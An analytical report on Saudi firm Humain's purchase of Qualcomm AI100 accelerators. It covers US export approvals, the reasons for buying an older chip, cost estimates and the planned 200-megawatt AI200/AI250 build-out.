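The approval's conditions are just as hard to check, because they are public only in general terms. G42 and Humain had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS said it was still discussing with them and would monitor. Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* that people familiar with the approvals declined to give details of the security conditions. An outsider therefore can't tell whether Humain's obligations restrict Chinese customers, require inspections or cover Qualcomm's hardware as well as Nvidia's.

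### The dispute over chips for the Gulf

The Commerce Department argues that the exports promote "continued American AI dominance" and spread American technology among allies. It presented the approvals as a result of the AI partnerships the United States had signed with Saudi Arabia and the UAE. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), a policy memo from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, calls the approach "Compute Diplomacy" and argues that the approvals set a regulatory precedent. G42 (2025) welcomed its approval as a sign of "bilateral trust". Varghese reports in *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* that an upgrade of the UAE's export control status has since made it easier for the country to get American chips.

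This argument assumes that a customer refused American chips would buy elsewhere, most likely from a Chinese supplier, and that a country whose data centres run on American chips will stay closer to the United States. The second assumption is harder to test. Software and trained staff tie a customer to a supplier, but a government can run American chips and still cooperate with China in other fields.

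Opponents worry about Saudi Arabia's links to China. Kahn (2025) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain* that some national security experts point out that the country has defence technology agreements with China and that Saudi companies, including Aramco, openly use models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Aramco has become more relevant to this argument since it acquired its stake in Humain. Officials in the Biden administration had similar concerns about G42's Chinese connections and held up its Nvidia chips. Even after Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, partly to resolve the problem, both companies complained of slow approvals.

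A Saudi company that downloads a Chinese model such as DeepSeek's and runs it on American chips doesn't give China any computing power. This is evidence of business ties, which might make other cooperation more likely, but it isn't diversion in itself. The defence agreements are a more serious concern because they involve the sort of military use that export controls are meant to prevent.

Diversion can mean smuggling chips to China or renting them to Chinese companies without moving them. Smuggling AI100s would make little sense when BIS will consider applications to sell China chips with up to seven times the Pro chip's TPP. Renting is the more realistic risk, since Humain's business is selling computing to others. Until November 2026, any restriction on renting had to come from the unpublished conditions of the approvals. In the new rule, BIS describes the danger as access to enough computing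 power for "training or running" advanced models, which could help with weapons development or cyber-espionage. The concern therefore includes inference chips, though 1,024 AI100 cards add little to it compared with 35,000 GB300s.

Loss of control is the more lasting objection. Once chips are in Riyadh, the US government depends on the operator's records to know who uses them, and Kahn reports that Humain wants to supply 6% of the world's AI computing power by 2034. BIS says it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower export control status. Such threats probably work against a company that plans to keep buying American chips every year, but they can't undo access a customer has already had.

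## Reasons for buying an older chip

Humain has published no full account of why it started with AI100s. Export rules don't explain the choice, because Humain already had US approval to buy far more powerful Nvidia chips. In the LinkedIn post on the delivery, as Ismail paraphrases it, Amin mentioned efficiency, low latency and building "with speed and purpose", which could apply to almost any chip. The other explanations are journalists' guesses or inferences from what Humain and Qualcomm were doing at the time.

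### Scarcity of newer chips

Ferreira suggested that Humain bought what was available because the latest chips were on back order for "at least months if not years". Qualcomm executives said on the company's earnings call that month that the most advanced chip factories were short of capacity and that memory makers were moving production to the high-bandwidth memory used in AI data centres. An analyst on the call said memory makers could meet only 50 to 70% of demand.

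The AI100 avoids both bottlenecks because it is a 7-nanometre chip that uses ordinary phone memory. Phone memory was also scarce by then, because its makers preferred to produce the more profitable kind, but Humain's order needed little of it. The 131 TB in 1,024 Ultra cards is about the same as in 11,000 phones with 12 GB each.

Humain's other suppliers offer a partial test of the explanation.

| Supplier | Hardware | Quantity | Timing |
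|---|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm | AI100 | 1,024 accelerators | Delivered February 2026 |
| Nvidia | GB300 | 18,000 processors | Announced May 2025 |
| Nvidia | Expansion of the earlier deal | 84 MW, including 50 MW for a US customer | Reported October 2026 |
| AMD | Overall plan | 500 MW | Announced May 2025 |
| AMD | MI355X | No figure given | Serving customers by early September 2026 |
| AMD | MI400 series | Up to 250 MW | Due online in the second half of 2027 |
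| Groq | Groq's own chips | No figure given | Running by September 2026 |

The AMD dates come from Evertiq, which also reports that the joint venture between AMD, Cisco and Humain aims for up to 1 gigawatt by 2030. The source for the Groq entry is only a passing mention in Middle East AI News' *Adobe moves AI workloads*. Humain could also get Nvidia hardware and Amazon's own AI chips through Amazon, as part of a joint plan to invest more than $5 billion in Saudi Arabia, according to Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership* (2025).

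The timing fits Ferreira's guess fairly well. The AI100s arrived about six months before the report that AMD's processors were live, and Nvidia's October expansion doesn't show what Humain could have obtained in February.

The quantities fit the scarcity explanation much less well. By the measure in the US export rules, 1,024 Ultras are equivalent to about 120 GB300s, which Nvidia sells in racks of 72. Scarcity explains the purchase only if Humain, which had 18,000 GB300s on order, could not get two racks of them. That is possible if the whole order was months away, but the AI100s would then have been a very small stopgap. The October expansion alone is at least 250 times phase one's estimated power draw.

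A simpler version of the explanation is that Humain had to take the AI100 if it wanted Qualcomm racks in February, because the AI200 was not ready. In March 2026 Qualcomm was still promising that AI200 racks would "begin deployment this year". After the Dragonfly launch in June, Digital Citizen's *Qualcomm Dragonfly Expands Into AI Data Centers* reported that the AI200 was "currently sampling", meaning that selected customers were getting early units to test. This explanation leaves open why Humain wanted Qualcomm racks so early.

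### Getting ready for the AI200

One reason for Humain to buy AI100s would be to learn how to compile and serve models, and how to deal with failed chips, before the AI200s came.

Much of the work on the AI100 should carry over to the newer chips, because Qualcomm's software for the two generations overlaps. Converge Digest's *Qualcomm expands data center AI portfolio* lists ONNX, vLLM and the Efficient Transformers library for the AI200 and AI250, and these are also the main tools for the AI100. Humain would probably have to recompile its models and tune them again for the new chip's memory. Experience with the AI100's cooling would help little, because the AI200 racks are liquid-cooled.

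The companies' activities over the winter support this explanation. Engineers at Qualcomm's new centre in Riyadh needed hardware to work on, and the AI100 was the chip Qualcomm could supply. On the February call, Amon also said Qualcomm was working with Humain on "third-party workloads", meaning other companies' software.

The order is again hard to explain by its size, this time because it is too large. A few servers are enough to learn how to compile a model. A thousand cards make more sense as practice for running a commercial service, with real customers, automatic scheduling and enough hardware that something regularly breaks. Preparation therefore explains the choice of chip better than it explains the size of the order, unless Humain also expected to sell the capacity.

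Cerebras, another chip company, has used the AI100 as a stopgap before. According to The Next Platform's *How Qualcomm Can Compete With Nvidia For Datacenter AI Inference* (2025), Cerebras was passing inference work to racks of AI100s in March 2024 because they did it more cheaply than its own machines could at the time. By that September, Cerebras had adapted its software to run inference on its own hardware, and The Next Platform heard no more about the AI100s. Humain's AI100s could be useful for a similarly short time, until the AI200 racks arrive.

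### Adobe's role

Adobe was the only customer Amin named in February. Its agreement with Humain, from the previous November, covers several kinds of model, only some of which involve Qualcomm's racks.

Humain's partnership with Adobe mainly concerns Firefly Foundry, Adobe's custom-model service. Adobe (2025) said that Humain would use it to create models of Arab and Saudi culture, spanning images, video, audio and 3D. The two companies were also "exploring" whether to put Humain's language model, ALLaM, into Adobe's document program Acrobat. Qualcomm's racks, then planned to be AI200s and AI250s, would generate images and video. Cyprus Mail's *Adobe and Qualcomm partner with Saudi-backed AI firm Humain* (2025) likewise reported that the Qualcomm chips would generate videos from Humain's models.

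Ferreira guessed that the AI100s would be fine for "basic image-fill and generation tasks", which is technically plausible. Most image generators are diffusion models, which gradually turn random noise into a picture over many passes. Each pass works on the whole picture, so the speed depends more on arithmetic than on reading the model's weights from memory, and the Ultra's slow memory matters less than it does in a chatbot. Qualcomm's software also supports the image generator Flux. But Ferreira inferred the use from Adobe's line of business, and neither Adobe nor Humain has said that the AI100s edit or generate images.

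Adobe did move a different kind of work, which Qualcomm described in August 2026 as "regional AI data captioning" without explaining the term. Captioning normally means having a model write a short description of a picture or video so that the file can be searched or used to train an image generator. Adobe and Humain were developing an image model for Saudi users at the time, so the captions may have been for its training data, though neither company has said so.

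Captioning would suit the AI100 well. The output is short, nobody is waiting for it, and the operator can process pictures in large batches. The Ultra also has enough memory, since the UCSD team ran a 90-billion-parameter vision model on a single card. The companies haven't named the captioning model.

This work probably runs on the racks from February. The "Dragonfly" label in Qualcomm's announcement suggests the AI200, although Qualcomm (2026) introduced the name for its entire data centre range.

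Judging by the production schedule, however, Adobe's captions probably run on AI100s, unless they run on early test units of a newer chip. The AI200 was still sampling in the summer, and Peddie reported in *Qualcomm targets AI data centers* that Qualcomm planned to produce Dragonfly in its 2027 financial year, which began around October 2026. Middle East AI News expected the newer chips in "later phases" of Humain's facility, which implies that they weren't there yet.

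On 31 August, Adobe (2026) still listed the joint image model as "coming soon" and didn't name the hardware that would run it. The model is part of an offer, planned for the end of 2026, that would give more than 27 million people in Saudi Arabia a year's free access to Adobe's tools. Serving even a small share of them would be a much bigger job than captioning files.

Adobe's needs don't explain very well why Humain chose the AI100, because the agreement named other chips and the first workload came about six months after the racks did. But having Adobe as a customer gave Humain a reason to get some Qualcomm hardware working early.

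### The wider partnership

Humain and Qualcomm were working together on several projects besides the racks, including the Horizon Ultra laptop, which they had worked on for more than 12 months by August 2026. An early data centre order would have let the companies keep developing their relationship while the AI200 was unfinished.

Qualcomm had an interest in such an order because it gave Amon a shipment to show investors. According to Constellation Research's *Qualcomm CEO Amon*, Amon expected significant data centre revenue in the 2028 financial year and thought Humain would probably bring it forward to 2027. In September 2026 Amon told Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) that Humain had been the first customer when Qualcomm began developing its data centre plans.

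Humain's benefit is harder to identify. It got Qualcomm engineers on its premises, some influence as the first customer for the AI200, and another supplier besides Nvidia and AMD. A buyer planning several gigawatts of capacity can use a third supplier in price negotiations even if it buys little from that supplier. But the laptops didn't require AI100s, since any data centre can handle their harder requests.

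Humain's partnership with Qualcomm fits the size of the order better than a chip shortage does. A thousand cards are enough for a public announcement and a working service, and they cost little compared with Humain's other plans. However, no document shows that Humain bought the racks to please Qualcomm.

### Low power and the electricity bill

Qualcomm sells its accelerators mainly on efficiency. Albasrawi (2026) reports in *Qualcomm views Saudi AI boom as opportunity for industrial tech* that Qualcomm executives were promoting low-power computing for Saudi Arabia's sovereign data centres in September 2026. Amin also mentioned efficiency, so low power may have been one of Humain's reasons.

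It can't have saved much money. A card that draws 150 watts all year uses

0.15 kW × 8,760 hours = 1,314 kWh.

Saudi business tariffs have been roughly 5 to 8 US cents per kilowatt-hour, depending on the type of customer, so the electricity for one card costs about $66 to $105 a year. Phase one probably draws 270 to 330 kilowatts, including the rest of the servers and the cooling. At those rates, powering the whole installation costs $118,000 to $231,000 a year, or about $115 to $226 per card. Even if a rival's hardware needed twice the energy for the same work, choosing the Ultra would save Humain only the same amount each year.

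Power matters more where a site can't get enough of it. An operator with one spare megawatt and a long wait for a bigger grid connection wants as many tokens as possible from that megawatt, almost regardless of the electricity price. But the AI100 isn't the obvious choice there either, because the GB300 produced nearly five times as many tokens per joule in the available 70B results.

The Ultra has a clearer advantage in older buildings, where the limit is often the power and cooling available to each rack. A rack of 72 GB300s draws 120 to 145 kilowatts, according to The Next Platform, and needs liquid cooling. A server with 16 Ultras draws about 3.3 kilowatts and can be cooled with fans. A data centre with 15 kilowatts per rack could put four of these servers in each and fit all of phase one into 16 racks, but it couldn't take a GB300 rack without major work. It isn't publicly known whether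 Humain's site has such limits.

### The price of the cards

Hardware usually costs far more than electricity, so the value of the purchase depends mainly on what Humain paid. Neither company has published the price, and there is no reliable public figure for an AI100 Ultra. The Next Platform's analysis uses $4,000 per card, which is its guess for the future AI200.

It is still possible to estimate the price at which the Ultra would have matched newer hardware. At the rate Qualcomm measured in April 2024, 1,024 Ultras produce about 365,000 tokens a second on a 70B model. Nvidia's published result for a similar model is 15,650 per GB300, so about 23 GB300s would do the same work. That is a third of a rack, and The Next Platform puts a full rack at around $4 million:

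23.3 ÷ 72 × $4 million ÷ 1,024 cards ≈ $1,270 per Ultra.

If Qualcomm's software achieved the fourfold improvement the company has said is possible, the figure would rise to about $5,060. Both figures slightly overstate the Ultra's value, because the GB300 price includes the rest of the rack and the Ultra still needs servers. They are also rough because the two tests used different settings. For large models, though, the purchase was probably poor value unless Humain paid a few thousand dollars or less per card.

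The Next Platform also criticised the AI100 for the space it takes up, calculating that matching four or eight of Nvidia's older A100s could take one to four racks of Qualcomm cards. That seems too harsh. The publication apparently read the UCSD efficiency ratios the wrong way round, since it put the A100s ahead on GPT-2 and Granite, the models on which the Ultra did best. At the revised UCSD speeds, six Ultras match eight A100s on Granite 8B, and about 17 match them on Nemotron 70B. Only the worst result, on a compressed 8B model, requires as many as 141 cards, or roughly one rack.

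### Falling prices and smaller models

A low purchase price might not make an older chip worth buying, because the price of a given level of AI performance has recently been falling by roughly a factor of ten a year. An Ultra running a 70B model nonstop at 356 tokens a second would produce 11.2 billion tokens a year. If Humain could sell them at a steady 50 cents per million, the card would bring in about $5,600 a year. If the price instead started at 50 cents and fell smoothly by a factor of ten each year, the card would bring in about $2,200 in the first year, $220 in the second and $22 in the third. The third year's income wouldn't cover the electricity, and a $4,000 card would never have paid for itself. The 50-cent starting price is an assumption, but a different one wouldn't change the rate of decline.

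A buyer who doesn't need the capacity yet can usually get much more for the same money by waiting a year. No workload was publicly known for the six months between the delivery and Adobe's captioning, so if the racks were idle then, the delay was expensive.

One argument for buying the AI100 is that many jobs don't need a large model or a new chip. An Arabic office assistant or a photo-captioning program, for example, may not need anything better. In Network World's *Qualcomm goes all-in on inferencing with purpose-built cards and racks*, the analyst Kimball called the AI100 "a strong inference chip", and another analyst, Young, said that hardware built for inference can be more cost-effective. Neither remark includes figures, but both get some support from mixture-of-experts models such as gpt-oss-120b, which suit the AI100 Ultra's slow memory.

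Prices are also falling partly because models are improving, which benefits owners of old chips too. Humain could replace the 70B model in the example with a newer, smaller one that gives better answers and runs several times faster on the same card. Its income would then fall more slowly than calculated, provided Qualcomm's software supports the new model soon enough. Humain would still become less competitive with companies running the same model on newer chips.

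The AI100 may be good enough for Humain's work and still have been a bad purchase if Humain paid too much. A large discount would make the deal sensible for both companies. Qualcomm had finished designing the chip years earlier and badly wanted a prominent customer, so it could afford to sell the cards cheaply or include them in the larger AI200 deal. Without the contract, though, this remains a guess.

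## From phase one to 200 megawatts

Publicly, the larger AI200 deal is only a target. Qualcomm's October 2025 announcement of 200 megawatts "starting in 2026" included no end date, no split between AI200 and AI250 racks, and no purchase commitment.

Some reports left out the word "starting". The Decoder expected the first large-scale roll-out in 2026, with Qualcomm's chips delivering "up to 200 megawatts of performance", although megawatts measure the power the machines use, not their speed. Middle East AI News gave the end of the year as the date for the full 200 megawatts, which was never realistic. At the AI200 rack's current power rating, 200 megawatts would supply about 1,430 racks. If the first had arrived on 1 October, Humain would have had to install 15 or 16 a day until 31 December.

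It is also unclear what the 200 megawatts include. In October the figure described the racks, but in November Qualcomm called it "data center capacity", which might also cover cooling. If cooling and electrical losses add 30%, as assumed earlier for phase one, 200 megawatts of racks would need a site with about 260 megawatts, and a 200-megawatt site could power only about 1,100 racks.

### The AI200 and AI250

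An AI200 card has 768 GB of memory, six times as much as the AI100 Ultra. Qualcomm's *AI200* product page lists 56 cards and 43 TB of memory per rack. The memory is LPDDR5X, a newer version of the phone memory on the AI100. The rack reads it at 414 TB/s, or 7.4 TB/s per card, more than 13 times the Ultra's speed. For a 70B model compressed to 55 GB, this raises the maximum speed for one user on one card from about 10 tokens a second to about 134.

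At the MWC trade fair in early 2026, Qualcomm showed a model with 350 billion parameters running on one AI200 card. At 16 bits per parameter, such a model takes 700 GB, which just fits. Qualcomm also wrote that one card can support a trillion parameters, and a footnote specifies a 16-bit model. That can't be literally true, because a trillion parameters take 2,000 GB at 16 bits. Even compressed to MXFP6, they would take 781 GB, slightly too much. Perhaps Qualcomm meant a model published at 16 bits and then compressed to about 4.

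Qualcomm listed the rack's power as 160 kilowatts when it launched the AI200 in October 2025 and now lists 140. The lower figure may reflect a finished design. The racks use direct liquid cooling, in which coolant flows through metal plates attached to the chips. The specifications also list air cooling, but in a 140-kilowatt rack, air probably cools only the parts that produce less heat, unless Qualcomm also plans a less dense version.

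The AI200 saves more space than electricity. A 140-kilowatt AI200 rack works out at 2.5 kilowatts per card, including each card's share of the other equipment, and provides about 3.0 GB/s of memory bandwidth per watt. An AI100 Ultra provides about 2.7 GB/s per watt if its server draws 205 watts per card, the figure implied by Qualcomm's image classification benchmark. Bandwidth per watt, the measure that matters most when a model writes an answer for one user, therefore improves by only about 10%. The comparison is rough because it uses a thermal rating for the AI200 and a measured draw for the AI100 Ultra. It also ignores arithmetic speed, which matters for long prompts and large batches and should be better on the newer chip.

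The AI250 is a much bigger change. Qualcomm's *AI250* page lists the same memory capacity as the AI200 and the same 140 kilowatts per rack, but 18 times the "effective" bandwidth per card, at 133 TB/s. At the launch, GamesBeat's *Qualcomm marches into the data center with AI chips* described the design only as an innovative memory architecture. Qualcomm (2026) gave more details in June.

In an ordinary accelerator, the model's weights travel over a limited number of wires from the memory chips to the processor that multiplies them. In the AI250, Qualcomm stacks computing circuits directly on the memory, a design it calls High Bandwidth Compute. The connections can be shorter and more numerous, and the chip can work on the weights without first sending them across the card. The "effective" 133 TB/s is presumably the rate at which the stacked circuits get their data, not the rate at which data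 can reach the rest of the card.

If memory bandwidth were the only limit, one AI250 card could generate about 2,400 tokens a second for one user of the 70B model. Real speeds will be far lower, because at that pace other delays, such as communication between chips, would take up most of the time. Qualcomm advertises four to eight times better performance per watt than systems built on graphics processors, but this is its own estimate and refers to memory bandwidth per watt. Independent testers can't measure tokens per joule until the hardware is available.

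### How small phase one is

The table assumes that phase one is 1,024 Ultra cards and that Humain fills the whole 200 megawatts with AI200 racks at 140 kilowatts each. The power figure for phase one covers only the cards.

| | Phase one | One AI200 rack | 200 megawatts of AI200 racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks | 3 or 4 if full | 1 | about 1,430 |
| Cards | 1,024 | 56 | about 80,000 |
| Memory | 131 TB | 43 TB | about 61,000 TB |
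| Memory bandwidth | 561 TB/s | 414 TB/s | about 592,000 TB/s |
| Power | 154 kW | 140 kW | 200,000 kW |

The cards in phase one account for 0.08% of the planned power. Adding phase one's servers and cooling raises that share to between 0.14% and 0.17%. At the 2025 figure of 160 kilowatts per rack, the full plan would take 1,250 racks instead of 1,430. Neither adjustment much changes the comparison between phase one and the full plan.

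Phase one therefore draws about as much power as a single AI200 rack. It has three times that rack's memory, so it still has some use alongside the new hardware, but a single delivery of ten AI200 racks would be much larger. After completing phase one, Humain would still have more than 99.8% of the 200 megawatts left to build.

### Progress since February 2026

Some of the AI100s have probably been in service since about September, but the evidence is thin. It is mainly the September report by Middle East AI News that Adobe's captioning was already running. The newsletter credited the companies' own announcements and labelled the article as written and edited with AI assistance, so it may only have reworded them. But in Qualcomm's August announcement, Wassim Chourbaji, who heads its business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, referred to "real-world adoption this early", which suggests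 that work had already begun.

Even if Adobe's captioning is running, it may occupy only a few servers. It isn't publicly known how many of the 1,024 accelerators are switched on, or how busy they are.

It is also unclear whether any AI200 racks have reached Humain. Qualcomm was still sending out samples in the summer. Prior (2026), in *Qualcomm (NASDAQ*, reports that Qualcomm began shipping AI processors for cloud data centres in October. Those were most likely chips that Qualcomm makes to order for large cloud companies, so the report is weak evidence about deliveries to Humain.

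The two chief executives have talked more about the partnership than about deliveries. In June, Amin wrote in Qualcomm's *Partner Quote Sheet* that Qualcomm's new range would play "a key role" in Humain's plans for gigawatt-scale data centres. He gave no date and no figure for Qualcomm's share. In August he said building infrastructure was "only the starting point" and that what businesses could do with it mattered more.

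Amon called Humain the first data centre customer in a September interview with Asharq Al-Awsat, which took place at a Qualcomm event in Hawaii and ran under a headline about expanding the company's investments in Saudi Arabia. At the same event, according to Albasrawi, Qualcomm executives named sovereign data centres, which keep a country's data and computing under its own control, among their best growth prospects in the region. Both remarks suggest that Qualcomm still wants the Saudi business, but neither helps to date the arrival of a rack.

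### Humain's place in Qualcomm's data centre business

Humain was the only publicly announced data centre customer that Amon named in February 2026. By the end of the year Qualcomm had much larger customers. In April Qualcomm (2026) said that a custom chip for an unnamed leading "hyperscaler", a giant cloud company, was on track to start shipping later in the year. In September Qualcomm (2026) announced that it would develop several generations of custom inference chips with Amazon, along with optical links for Amazon's data centres. Qualcomm's agreement with Meta covers CPUs, which will go into production only in the second half of 2028, according to Qualcomm (2026).

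| Customer | What Qualcomm supplies | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Humain | AI100 accelerators, with AI200 and AI250 racks planned | AI100s delivered February 2026 |
| Unnamed large cloud company | Custom chip | First shipments due in late 2026 |
| Amazon | Custom inference chips and optical links | Announced September 2026 |
| Meta | CPUs | Production from the second half of 2028 |

The unnamed cloud company may be Amazon. Baburajan (2026), in *Qualcomm FY2026 Revenue Falls 2% to $43.24 Billion*, counts three customers across custom chips and AI accelerators but names only Amazon. Humain could be another of the three.

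The $4 billion that Hale attached to the Amazon deal is probably the price of Qualcomm shares that Amazon may buy, not the value of the chips. According to Constellation Research's *Qualcomm lands AWS deal for custom chips, interconnects* (2026), Amazon also received a warrant, the right to buy 25 million Qualcomm shares at $161.26 each. Using the whole warrant would cost Amazon $4.03 billion.

Qualcomm expects data centre revenue of at least $650 million in the quarter from October to December 2026 and $5 billion in its 2027 financial year, which ends in September 2027. According to Baburajan, the company wants to reach an annual rate of $7 billion by the end of that year, or $1.75 billion a quarter. If the first quarter brings in about $650 million and the last $1.75 billion, the two in between have to average about $1.3 billion, twice as much as the first, to reach $5 billion. The target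 for the 2029 financial year is more than $15 billion, according to Qualcomm (2026).

Most of this growth doesn't depend on Humain. According to Prior, two large cloud customers account for most of the $5 billion. In November 2025, Amon told investors that Humain would probably bring significant data centre revenue forward by a year. The revenue is now expected in that earlier year, but mainly from other customers.

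Qualcomm doesn't publish its revenue from Humain. In its results for April to June 2026, Qualcomm (2026) divided its chip revenue into handsets, cars and the "internet of things", a broad category that includes PCs and industrial devices. The three add up to the total of $8,504 million, so they must include any sales to Humain in that quarter, most likely under the internet of things. Prior describes the data centre business as too new to have appeared in any reported quarter. But Amon said in February that shipments to Humain had started, so either Qualcomm counted that income under another heading or Prior means only the new products.

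The value of the full 200 megawatts is equally uncertain. The Next Platform guessed a price of $4,000 for an AI200 card, which would make 80,000 cards worth $320 million. If Qualcomm could charge the roughly $4 million per rack that the same publication estimates for Nvidia's GB300, the plan would be worth $5.7 billion. The lower total is probably too low, because $4,000 per card is about $5 per gigabyte of memory, with nothing left over for the processor, and the total leaves out the rest of the rack. Both totals are illustrations based on estimates, not forecasts of what Humain will pay.

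### What could delay the build-out

The chip schedule is the most immediate constraint. Qualcomm expects to ship commercial samples of the AI250 in mid-2027. Customers normally test samples for some months before installing large numbers, so an AI250 roll-out in Riyadh before 2028 would be quick. Until then, Humain would have to use the AI200 for whatever it wants to install.

Humain also has a reason to wait for the AI250, which, if it performs as advertised, will provide 18 times the AI200's effective memory bandwidth in the same rack space and with the same 140 kilowatts. A buyer who fills 200 megawatts with AI200s in 2027 could regret it a year later, especially since the price of AI output has been falling so fast. It would be sensible to take a modest number of AI200 racks for customers who already need them and keep most of the power for the AI250. The build-out would then look slow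 for several years even if nothing had gone wrong. Qualcomm plans an AI300 for 2028 with three times the AI250's bandwidth, so Humain will have the same reason to wait again.

The best sign that the schedule is holding would be a named customer running AI200 racks for paying users, whether or not that customer is Humain. Qualcomm's product pages are not a reliable sign, because they mark both the AI200 and the AI250 as "Active" although samples of the AI250 are still months away.

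Site power is harder to track from outside. Humain's projects with Nvidia, AMD and Amazon compete with Qualcomm's racks for grid connections, buildings and construction crews. Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division and Humain will make up to 50 megawatts available by 2028. Adding the Nvidia expansion reported by The National and the AMD systems reported by Evertiq brings the total to as much as 384 megawatts, nearly twice the Qualcomm plan. This total may count some capacity twice, since Amazon could be the unnamed American customer for 50 megawatts of Nvidia hardware.

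These other projects also give an idea of the pace. Amazon's 50 megawatts may take until 2028, even with one of the world's most experienced data centre builders involved. Good evidence of progress on Qualcomm's racks would be a named site with liquid cooling and a stated number of megawatts set aside for them. A general announcement of new Humain capacity wouldn't be enough, because the capacity could go to any of its suppliers.

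Memory is a risk mainly because of its price. The AI200 doesn't need high-bandwidth memory, but it needs a lot of phone memory, which Qualcomm said on its February earnings call was scarce. The full plan would take about 61 million gigabytes, as much as 5.1 million phones with 12 GB each. According to Baburajan, 255 million phones shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, so the plan would need only about 2% as much memory as that quarter's phones would at 12 GB each.

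Suppliers could probably provide that much memory over several years, but Humain or Qualcomm has to pay for it. Each extra dollar per gigabyte adds $768 to the cost of a card, $43,000 to a rack and about $61 million to the plan. In July Qualcomm reported rising costs for memory, chip manufacturing and packaging, and said it was raising its prices. EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Handset Revenue Falls 26% in Fiscal Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that the company expects the full benefit to its margins in the second half of its 2027 financial year. If memory becomes a serious obstacle, the signs should appear in Qualcomm's quarterly outlook or in an AI200 card with less than 768 GB.

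Finding enough customers may be the hardest part. If AI200 racks produce tokens in proportion to their memory bandwidth, at the rate Qualcomm measured for the Ultra on a 70B model, 200 megawatts of them would generate about 385 million tokens a second, or 33 trillion a day. If all of the more than 27 million people covered by Adobe's planned free offer used Humain's racks, each would have to consume about 1.2 million tokens a day, roughly 900,000 words, to use the full capacity. Software agents can use that many, and generating images and video takes far more computing than generating text. But the estimate suggests that Humain needs large customers abroad, as the companies' talk of global inference services implies.

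There is a little evidence of demand beyond Adobe. In Qualcomm's quote sheet, the chairman of Master Works, a Saudi technology company, wrote that the company was working with Qualcomm and Humain on computer vision and data analysis for government bodies. Qualcomm expects other companies to follow Adobe onto the platform. A customer contract reserving a stated number of megawatts of Qualcomm hardware, as the American customer did with Nvidia's, would be much stronger evidence than another partnership announcement.
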